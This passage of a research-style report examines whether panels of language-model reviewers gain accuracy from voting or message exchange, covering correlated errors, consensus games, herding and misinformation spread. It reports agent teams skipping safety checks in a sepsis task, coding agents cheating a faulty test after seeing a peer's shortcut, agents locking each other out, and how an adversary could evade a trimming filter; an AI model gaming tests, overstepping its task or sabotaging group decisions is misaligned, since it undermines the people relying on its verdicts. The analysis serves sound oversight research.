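To measure how much this overlap reduced the panel's accuracy, Kohli estimated how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for pairs on which people disagreed little, moderately or a lot. A simulation then drew each judge's vote independently at those rates. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time and the real one 72.0% of the time, a gap of 22 points. Differences in difficulty between the three groups explained only 6.8% of this gap, and splitting the pairs into ten groups raised that to 13.5%.

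Voting was less accurate than it would have been with independent errors because the judges often erred on the same pairs. All nine judges were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas independent errors would have made all nine wrong on less than one pair. The judges voted unanimously on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

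Kohli repeated the test on two other sets of language questions and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

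Better ways of combining the votes recovered little of the loss. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy raised the main result from 72.0% to 72.2%. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates accuracy without labels, lowered it to 70.7%. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed about a tenth of the gap. Weights based on the correlations closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but lowered the AlphaNLI result by 2.5 points. Ai and colleagues obtained similarly small gains with log-odds weights.

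### Whether ambiguous labels explain the result

People disagree about the right answer on many of the sentence pairs. In the main test, at least 80% of the annotators chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. A model that takes a reasonable minority view is therefore marked wrong, and if all nine models take that view, they are counted as sharing an error when they may only share an opinion. The 51 pairs that every judge got "wrong" provide some support for this objection. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the judges' answers on these pairs, and on 22 of them no label had the support of half the annotators.

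But the judges' errors still overlap where the labels are clearer. The judges had 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs with strong human agreement, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed answers that don't depend on an annotator majority. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels from the annotators' real answers to each item. The simulated people share only the item, so any overlap in their errors comes from its difficulty or ambiguity. These panels had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three sets of language questions. So ambiguity can explain part of the overlap among the models, but not why a panel of nine has only about two effective votes. Ambiguity probably does inflate the 22-point gap, since the gap was 6.8 points on RewardBench, although a more accurate panel also has less room to fall short.

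None of these tasks closely resembles an access review, but the approve-or-reject tasks of Li and Hai, which include code review, come closer. Li and Hai treat each verdict as the result of applying a cutoff to a hidden continuous score, and estimate how strongly two models' scores correlate. For open models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. Hidden scores correlate more strongly than verdicts do. For reviewers that err half the time, a score correlation of 0.60 corresponds to a verdict correlation of 0.41, and for more accurate reviewers the verdict correlation is somewhat lower. The two studies therefore roughly agree.

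Li and Hai also derive the floor for a simplified panel whose members are equally accurate and equally correlated. If the hidden correlation is 0.6 and each reviewer is right 80% of the time, the majority would still be wrong 14% of the time in an unlimited panel, so voting would remove less than a third of a single reviewer's errors.

### When every model is wrong

Kohli's panel of judges included GPT-4o and other models that newer ones have since overtaken. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and measured how often all of them fail on the same question. Any method that picks one of the models' answers, such as voting, weighted voting or routing each question to one model, must get those questions wrong. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 100% minus the percentage of questions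 that every model gets wrong. A discussion can beat this limit only by producing an answer that no model gave on its own.

All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A perfect selector, which would choose a correct answer whenever at least one model gave one, would therefore have scored about 94.8%, 11 points above the best single model's 83.6%. On an easier mix of questions with 15 models, the best of the four routers Chen tried captured only 9% of the possible gain.

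Developers often use the correlation between pairs of models to decide whether to combine them. Chen proves that with three or more models, this correlation does not determine the all-wrong rate. For example, the two nine-member panels described earlier have identical error rates and pairwise correlations, but all nine reviewers fail together on 3.9% of requests in the panel with the bad snapshot and on 0.05% in the other. In Chen's data, a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation among the 67 models predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3% of the MATH-500 problems, less than half the observed rate.

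The question format also affects how often every model is wrong. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen removed the answer options, every model failed on 10 of the 79 questions that could be fully graded. With a few fixed options, some model in a large pool will often pick the right one, if only by guessing. Approval votes have only two options, so a low all-wrong rate is weak evidence that they are safe. In the example with the bad snapshot, all nine reviewers are wrong on 3.9% of requests, but the majority is wrong on 13.3%.

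*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of majority voting missing answers that some models got right. It tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5% alone. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

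In Manrique and colleagues' study, the majority vote scored almost ten points above the 15 models' average of 74.6% and beat 11 of them, so their conclusion that majority voting does not help is too broad. The vote lost to the four strongest models, whose votes counted the same as those of models scoring below 60%. A vote among the top four might have done better, but they did not report one.

On some of the hardest questions, the models' errors also had an obvious common cause. All 15 models missed one question that referred to an administrative resolution the prompt did not include, a problem that better models would not have fixed.

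### Why separate developers end up with the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some of this agreement is probably due to wrong options that would tempt anyone. But one model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

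On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that agreement on wrong answers was about 7 points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even after allowing for shared company and architecture. A company that replaces its reviewers with more accurate ones may therefore get fewer errors but more overlap among those that remain. In approval votes, two reviewers who wrongly approve a request have necessarily made the same choice, so the relevant overlap is in which requests they get wrong.

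Software engineers met this problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, then ran each program on the same million test cases.

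Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Some failures came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of the programs. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. The shared faults that the researchers examined involved programs from both universities, so different teachers and classmates had not prevented them.

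Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* defended it. The original paper claimed only that voting may be less reliable than independence predicts. No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one test, so a majority of all 27 would have been right every time. Errors can be far from independent and still be too rare to outvote the correct answers in a large panel. Language-model reviewers that err on 30% of cases have much less margin. The experiment has become relevant again because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

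### Using different model families

Mixing models from different companies often reduces the overlap in their errors only slightly. In Kohli's main test, the two same-family pairs had error correlations of about 0.44, while pairs from different families averaged 0.39. The three highest correlations were all between models from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

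Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why less correlation may not mean many fewer shared mistakes. If two reviewers wrongly accept bad claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two reviewers with error rates of 30%, reducing the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance of a shared error from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but reducing both error rates to 25% lowers it to 13.0%. A more diverse but slightly less accurate reviewer can therefore increase the chance of a shared error.

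Gorbett and colleagues tested whether model errors are independent, using 15 open models from five families. In their main comparison, they trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

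Choosing models by how they behave looks more promising than choosing them by which company made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models write. They compressed pairs of responses to the same open-ended prompt, both separately and together. Texts with similar structure compress better together, so this measures the distance between models without labelled answers. They corrected the distance for the texts' length and mix of characters. Models that were further apart shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after allowing for ability and similarity of meaning.

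Panels of five chosen for diversity in this way gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than panels of similar ability. Part of that drop may come from questions where no answer got three votes, since these counted as unanswered rather than wrong. The same improvement would lower the nine reviewers' rate of wrong majorities from 13.3% to about 12%, which is useful but would not make their errors independent.

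Diversity also helps only when the models are similarly accurate. Across all 455 possible trios of the 15 models Chen compared, a majority vote scored an average of 10 points below the trio's best member on hard questions, because two weaker models could outvote it. But when Chen chose models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points.

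### Changing the prompts or the evidence

Asking the same model again adds almost nothing to a vote. Li and Hai found a median hidden correlation of 1.00 between repeated samples from one model, and a majority of three samples barely reduced the loss. Kohli rephrased the question, reversed the order of the labels and raised the sampling temperature, but the effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced that number to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

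Giving reviewers different evidence reduces errors from causes such as the out-of-date snapshot. If each of the nine reviewers used its own source, and each source was misleading on one request in ten independently of the others, the majority would be wrong 9.9% of the time instead of 13.3%.

A company is more likely to have two or three sources, such as a snapshot, a live export of permissions and a log of recent changes. Suppose it gives each of three sources to three different reviewers. The average correlation falls to a quarter of its previous value, and the effective number of votes rises from 3.6 to 6.5. But the majority is wrong 13.8% of the time, slightly more often than before. All three sources rarely mislead at once, but exactly one misleads on 24% of requests, and if its three reviewers are all wrong, two more mistaken votes make a wrong majority. The extra sources help in larger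 panels, where the floor on the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers only vote. If they compared their sources before voting, they would find the problem by seeing a permission in the live export that is missing from the snapshot. The studies described here varied models, prompts and sampling but did not give panel members different evidence, so it is unknown how much comparing sources would help in practice.

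### Using the best single model

If the best model matches the panel, a company could use it alone and make eight fewer model calls. Much of the evidence favours using the best model alone. The best single judge beat the panel in three of Kohli's four tests and nearly tied in the fourth, and the best model beat the vote on Colombian law. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, the best of ten three-member juries scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best individual.

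That model is hard to identify in advance. Researchers in these studies picked the winner after seeing the answers, which inflates its score. The winner also changes with the task. In Kohli's tests, Qwen3-32B was the best judge on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI and RewardBench. Even with 305 legal questions, Manrique and colleagues could not reliably separate the models ranked second, third and fourth. A company with only a few dozen reviewed access requests to test models on may well choose a mediocre one. In the Colombian test, the expected score of a model picked at random was ten points below the vote's.

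Disagreement within a panel also shows which answers are more likely to be wrong, a signal that a single model doesn't give. In Kohli's main test, the panel was right on 90.9% of unanimous items and 63.1% of the rest. A company could let its best model decide and have an engineer check the requests on which the other reviewers disagree, along with a sample of the unanimous ones.

### A measurement that would settle the question

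A company can't determine from benchmark results whether its own reviewers are independent enough, because the answer depends on its requests and evidence as well as its models. It would need a set of past and planted requests whose correct verdicts come from evidence the reviewers did not see, such as a complete export of live permissions. It could use half of the requests to choose the best single model and any voting weights, then compare that model with the panel on the other half. Choosing and testing on the same requests would favour whichever option did well on them by chance.

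The comparison should measure how often the majority is wrong with panels of three, nine and 25 members, separately for good and bad requests. If the error rate keeps falling as the panel grows, the remaining overlap in errors is tolerable and more votes are worth adding. If it levels off, more votes will no longer help. Rerunning the shared mistakes with corrected evidence would then show what to change, because any that remain come from a misreading the models share rather than from the evidence.

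Average correlations can be measured with fairly few test items. Kohli's estimate stabilized after 200 to 300. Measuring rare joint failures takes more. To be 95% confident that the majority wrongly approves fewer than 1% of bad requests, a company would have to test about 300 bad requests with no wrong approvals. For a limit of 0.1%, it would need about 3,000. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at the extremely low failure rates expected of life-critical software, no feasible experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

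A company without labels can detect some shared errors by asking each reviewer about a claim and its opposite. For example, it could ask separately whether a change keeps the account inside the isolation boundary and whether the change lets the account cross it. A reviewer that says yes to both must be wrong once, and if two reviewers do so on the same request, they share at least one error. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the rate of such double contradictions is a lower limit on how often both models accept the same false claim. When they applied the test to the models' written verdicts, after correcting for a tendency to say yes, it detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset and method. The test misses cases where both reviewers consistently believe an unsafe change is safe, so a low count of contradictions is no evidence that the panel is independent.

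## Whether language models can reach agreement by exchanging messages

Reviewers that exchange messages could compare their evidence and notice that a snapshot is out of date, which separate votes would not reveal. They could also settle details that don't suit a vote, such as how long the write access should last. For both uses, the models must reach a shared answer without the conversation making it worse. Experiments since 2024 suggest that small models often fail to agree even when nothing is at stake. More capable models agree more readily, but sometimes on an answer that a single agent with all the facts would have rejected.

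### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, each agent sent the others a proposal and a few sentences of reasoning, read theirs, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A game counted as valid consensus if every honest agent held the same number and that number was one of their starting values.

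Of 600 games without Byzantine agents, only 41.6% ended in valid consensus. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% for groups of four agents to 33.3% for groups of 16. Most failed games ran out of rounds.

Some prompts warned that the network might contain Byzantine agents, although these games had none. Qwen3-14B succeeded 59.1% of the time with the warning and 75.4% without it, and it took about twice as long to converge with the warning. The prompt without the warning told agents that everyone was honest, so that reassurance may explain part of the difference.

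The researchers then added one to four real Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. Even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced success, again mostly because games ran out of time. The honest agents always had enough votes to end the game, because eight votes meet the two-thirds threshold even with 12 agents. The Byzantine agents therefore succeeded by keeping the honest ones from converging, even though the rules made them send everyone the same message.

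Without Byzantine agents, a short program could win this game after one exchange of messages, because every agent would then have the same list of starting numbers and could pick the lowest. The prompt gave the models no such rule, only an instruction to look for the number that most agents were proposing. When 16 agents start with random numbers, rarely more than two or three share one, so each agent has to guess which number the others will move to. The experiment therefore shows that these models don't reliably come up with a shared rule, but it doesn't test whether they could follow one.

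### What a filter repairs

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents using Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model. The agents saw only the previous round's proposals. According to classical theory, there is an algorithm that lets this many honest agents agree despite up to seven Byzantine ones. The prompted agents failed with far fewer. In one set of tests, they agreed in seven games out of ten with no Byzantine agents, and in one out of ten with two. Extra rounds did not reliably help. With six Byzantine agents, the honest ones never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

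Success rose to about 100% when Anand and Pappas used a trimming filter to pass only the middle proposals to each model. Even with no Byzantine agents, success rose from 60% to 100% when the filter discarded six values from each end. This is probably because each agent then received only two or three values, which left little room for different choices.

The filter helped little on a network where some agents could not message each other directly, because the prompted agents already agreed in most games within the theoretical limit.

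In the fully connected games, the filter also kept working with more Byzantine agents than theory allows, because the attack was weak. The prompts instructed Byzantine agents to propose numbers near the top or bottom of the range, which are the values the filter discards, and did not mention the filter.

An adversary could evade the filter by proposing a number inside the honest range, which the filter cannot distinguish from an honest agent's number. The adversary could then change which values survive. In the earlier example, four honest agents hold 10, 11, 12 and 13, and the filter discards one value from each end. If the Byzantine agent proposes 10 instead of 50, the values left are 10, 11 and 12. If it proposes 13, they are 11, 12 and 13.

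This does little harm in the method of Dolev and colleagues, because its fixed averaging formula keeps bringing the honest values closer together. A prompted model has no fixed formula, so an adversary that keeps changing its number within the honest range might keep the models changing theirs. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that such an adversary could evade the filter, but did not test one.

### How a model responds to one message

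In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) tested how eight open models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) respond to a single message from a peer. The tests used 45 claims, of which 15 were true, 15 were popular falsehoods, such as the idea that goldfish have a three-second memory, and 15 had no settled answer. Each test showed the model a chat in which it had already stated a probability that the claim was true. A new message then reported a peer's probability, and the model answered again. Dhayalkar combined seven starting probabilities, seven peer probabilities and four ways of wording the message. Including controls without a peer, there were 73,080 tests.

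The study summarises each response with a realized weight. If the model starts at x, hears p from its peer and ends at x′, then

realized weight = (x′ − x) / (p − x)

If a model starts at 50%, receives a peer's estimate of 70% and moves to 60%, its realized weight is 0.5, because it moved half of the way to the peer's estimate. The weight is 0 if the model ignores the peer and 1 if it adopts the peer's estimate. Methods that reach agreement by averaging need every weight to be between 0 and 1. A model that overshoots to 80% has a weight of 1.5, and one that moves away from its peer to 45% has a weight of −0.25, so both end up outside the range between the two original estimates.

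Between 22% and 68% of answers fell outside this range, depending on the model. Some of these cases occurred because models also changed their probabilities when there was no peer message. The share was 4% to 38% when only answers that went against this drift were counted. When the two opinions were at least 30 points apart, 5% to 24% of answers moved away from the peer.

Responses like these can widen the gap between the highest and lowest opinions in a group, which averaging can never do. Dhayalkar also ran groups of 12 real agents for eight rounds, and the gap grew in 6% to 26% of rounds. When a program replayed the same exchanges with plain averaging, the gap never grew.

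Models also shift the group's average. When two agents move to the midpoint of their opinions, their average stays the same, so the group's final answer depends on its starting opinions. If each round instead adds a small amount b to the average, a group that starts at m₀ reaches m₀ + Tb after T rounds, up to the maximum. For example, a group that starts at 30% and gains two percentage points a round reaches 90% after 30 rounds. The starting average then affects only how long the group takes to become confident.

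To see where such drifts lead, Dhayalkar turned each model's measured responses into a formula and used it to simulate 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. Simulated populations of four of the eight models became confident in false claims. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B gained confidence about equally in true and false claims, so they were agreeing with whatever claim they saw rather than weighing evidence. Populations of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B accepted the false claims in 83% and 88% of runs. Size alone did not determine the outcome, because Qwen2.5-3B rejected the same claims. However, that model tended to lose confidence in claims generally, and groups of actual Qwen2.5-3B agents also came to doubt a true claim.

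The groups of 12 real agents gave similar results. On false claims, Qwen2.5-7B groups finished at an average of 73% and Gemma 3 4B groups at 79%, while Llama 3.1 8B groups fell to 14%. Changing which agents could receive each other's messages moved these averages by at most 11 percentage points.

The explanation for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B is incomplete. Averaged over the 15 false claims, single exchanges moved the two models down by 2.5 and 1.5 points, yet their groups drifted upwards. The tests with real groups used only two false claims, and drift probably varies with the claim and the agents' current opinions. Reviewers of an access request would exchange evidence as well as probabilities, which could weaken or strengthen the drift.

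Fixing the positions of a few agents doesn't solve the problem. When Dhayalkar held 10% of the simulated agents at 95%, the population's final average moved by at most 15 points, and the main effect was to prevent agreement. With Qwen2.5-3B, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 91% to 17%.

### Following the majority

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) reported that large groups of models had settled on one of two meaningless options without a leader or any instruction to agree. The study it described first appeared as a preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024). Each agent began with a random option. Then one agent at a time saw all the other agents' current choices and chose again.

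Most models tended to pick the more popular option, and one formula described nearly all of them. If m is the lead of option A as a share of the group, the chance that an agent chooses A is

P(A) = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm))

The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At β = 0, the model chooses at random. At β = 3, if a group of 50 is split 30 to 20, an agent has a 77% chance of choosing the leading option. A group reliably reaches full agreement if β is above about half the natural logarithm of the group's size. This threshold is 1.1 for nine agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

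For most models, β falls as the group grows, so each has a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested.

These groups probably did better than those in the number games because their task was easier. There were only two options, and only one agent changed its choice at a time, so an agent almost always had a clear majority to follow. As Öz points out, the agents had no right answer to find. The tendency to follow the majority produces quick agreement on a meaningless choice, but it could also make a reviewer drop a correct objection.

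Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested a case where the options had some merit of their own. Agents chose four songs from a list of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Only some agents could see how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents. The researchers tested 13 models, in groups of 720 agents, and compared the results with a well-known 2006 experiment in which people chose songs to download.

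Seeing the counts changed the outcome for every model. When the list put the most recommended songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who chose independently did. The models averaged four times the human figure on a standard measure of how far choices departed from independent ones. In 15 of the 16 human groups, people corrected early mistakes, with later choices matching the songs' independent appeal more closely than earlier ones did. The models showed almost no such correction on average.

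The comparison with humans is rough, because people listened to real songs and the models read lyrics. It still suggests a precaution for the access review, since the first few verdicts may decide the rest if reviewers vote one after another and can see a running total.

A group can even settle on an option its members would avoid individually. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a study by Flint, Aiello and colleagues in which pairs of agents repeatedly picked a word and got a reward if they matched. Some populations converged on the word their members initially disfavoured. Larger populations were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became nearly certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

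### False information among cooperative agents

Agents can unintentionally mislead each other if some of them have read something false. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to none, one, two or all three members of a group. They compared a debate with a majority vote on three separate answers, keeping the number of agents that had read the passage the same in both. Without this comparison, a debate can seem to resist false information only because most of its members never saw any.

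When one agent was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On questions of moral judgment it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse, because the misinformed agent persuaded some peers that would otherwise have outvoted it. When two or three agents were misinformed, debate was often better, by up to 24 points. But groups in which every agent had read the false passage were still 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that had not read it.

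The misinformed agents had more influence because they disagreed more often and because some of them spoke last. Other agents adopted their answers in 24% to 62% of cases when the misinformed agents spoke last, and in at most 17% when they spoke first. An agent that disagreed with a misinformed peer was no more likely to adopt its answer than that of any other peer it disagreed with.

A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when the group voted, and did no measurable harm when the information was true. In the number game, a warning about dishonest peers made agreement less likely, so it may be better to warn reviewers about their documents than about each other. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims did not help, because it spoke only after the others had stated their answers. Becker and colleagues used the passages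 most likely to mislead, so ordinary errors in a snapshot would probably do less damage.

### Teams that check less

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine agents (a project manager and eight programmers), all running the same model. The single agent and the team each had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals with the patients in the test, so the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice.

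Teams' programs missed more sepsis patients for the sake of the budget than single agents' programs did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, ranked the models differently. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how its model behaves alone, or from how the team did on another task.

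Transcripts of the sepsis task suggest a cause. Team members were less likely to run the complete program on real patient data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed it. Each programmer was responsible for one part, and users normally want agents to keep to their assigned tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. They estimated how much of each setup's advantage over the ordinary team remained after accounting for these three behaviours.

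| Setup | Advantage over the ordinary team | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 12 points |

The three behaviours account for most of the single agent's advantage but almost none of the document's effect, which probably came from making agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. This kind of analysis can't prove that the missing checks caused the gap, and the link was weaker for the news recommender.

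More communication did not reliably solve the problem. Group chat helped with some models but not others, and having agents review each other's work was unreliable even when the researchers told reviewers to consider safety. The most dependable fix was to combine the document with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. A panel of specialist reviewers could have the same weakness if the database reviewer and the backup reviewer each approve their own part of the access request and assume that someone else has checked the isolation boundary.

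### Whether stronger models agree better

Both number games and the study of single exchanges used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so their results may reflect weak models rather than a lasting limit. Other evidence partly supports this explanation. In *AgentsNet* (2025), a test of how well groups of models coordinate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.00 out of 1 on a consensus task, while Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.69 and Llama 4 Scout 0.67. De Marzo and colleagues also found that the limit on group size rose with a model's general ability. Reviewers that never reach agreement are therefore probably less of a concern for a company using current frontier models.

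Stronger models also follow the crowd less closely, at least in the song experiment. GPT-5's choices differed from independent choices about as much as people's did, while Gemma 3 4B's differed more than eight times as much. But Hashemi and colleagues found that less easily influenced models did not reliably correct the group's early mistakes.

Current models also differ widely from one another. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports a study by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School in which coding agents faced a faulty automated test and were told not to cheat it. In one experiment, 94% of agents broke the rule after seeing that a colleague's shortcut had passed, versus 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. But Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw such a shortcut.

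The test closest to the access review comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held private facts showing that the other was better. To succeed, an agent had to realise that its private fact mattered, mention it and persuade the others to act on it.

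A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly 100% of the time. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups using the other models succeeded in 17% to 36%. Four agents that each tossed a coin would have succeeded 31% of the time, if a two-to-two split counted as a failure. The models could work out the answer from the facts, so the groups must have failed to share those facts or to use them. A reviewer that is the only agent with the live export of permissions would be in the same position as an agent with a private fact.

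Anthropic also tested whether agents could resolve a conflict. It told three agents each to convert the same program into a different language, without telling them about each other. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some runs an agent used force before backing down.

These tests support a limited version of the objection. Stronger models are better at reaching some agreement, and the best are much better at pooling what they know. But the gap between the Mythos 5 groups and a single informed agent was about 15 points, and the teams that checked least in the sepsis task used one of the strongest models tested.

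### Letting code run the protocol

A second reply is that models should not run the protocol. Ordinary code can send the messages, count the votes and decide when to stop, while the models supply only proposals and verdicts. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this separation. It treats the rules for who communicates, who decides and how outputs combine as a separate layer, which engineers can specify and test without changing the models or the information available to them.

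*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) gives an example in which two models decide whether a patient has sepsis. Each model reads the notes and gives a verdict without seeing the other's. A program then passes each model's verdict and reasoning to the other, and repeats this until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. A proof guarantees that the exchange cannot deadlock (reach a point where it cannot continue). The proof does not guarantee that a model will finish its answer, so the program also needs a time limit, after which it can treat the model as having crashed.

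Models can still help write such programs. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) uses coding agents to develop new consensus protocols and measures how quickly the resulting programs reach decisions. Engineers can test or prove properties of a finished program, which they can't do for a procedure that a model makes up during the discussion.

For the write-access request, a program could collect nine verdicts, approve the change if seven match and reject it if the deadline passes first. This removes the most common failure in the number games, because the models no longer have to notice that they agree and vote to stop. Larger groups and warnings about adversaries can't stall the count either. If the group has to choose a duration, the program can both trim and average the proposals, which keeps the result within the range of the honest ones whatever an adversary sends.

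But a deadline produces a decision without resolving disagreement among the reviewers. If they split five to four, every part of the system will still record the same rejection. This meets the requirement of classical agreement, because the access-control service and the deployment tool won't act on different outcomes.

Code does not remove the failures that affect what the models propose. Reviewers who exchange messages through a program can still drift in their opinions, follow the majority or spread a false statement. Aegean, for example, counts matching answers with code, but its guarantee of quality assumes that agents never replace an answer with a worse one, which a program can't enforce. If the program passes no messages, these problems disappear, but the reviewers then vote separately and can't compare evidence.

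A program can still make some of these failures less likely. It can collect every reviewer's first verdict before showing any reviewer the others' verdicts, hide running totals, and vary who speaks last. It can also wait to finish until one reviewer has submitted a test of the whole change, but it can't make that reviewer interpret the test correctly.

The results from Anthropic suggest a more direct remedy for private facts. Single agents with all the facts were nearly always right, so the program could collect the snapshot, the live export and the change log, and give all three to every reviewer. Each reviewer could then see where the snapshot and the export disagree, and none would have to persuade the others that its document mattered. This works only for evidence that the program knows how to collect. If a reviewer found something unexpected while investigating, it would still have to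 tell the others, and they would have to take it seriously.

Code can count the verdicts in the sepsis example and the access review because each verdict is one of a few fixed values. Counting votes among nine freely written deployment plans would require a model to judge which plans match, so the count would be only as reliable as those judgments.

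## Whether a group can certify the meaning of a written plan

Classical protocols can count matching proposals because a program can tell whether two strings are identical. Language models rarely word the same plan identically. "Grant write access for 60 minutes" and "let the account edit data for one hour" propose the same thing, but a classical protocol would count them as different proposals.

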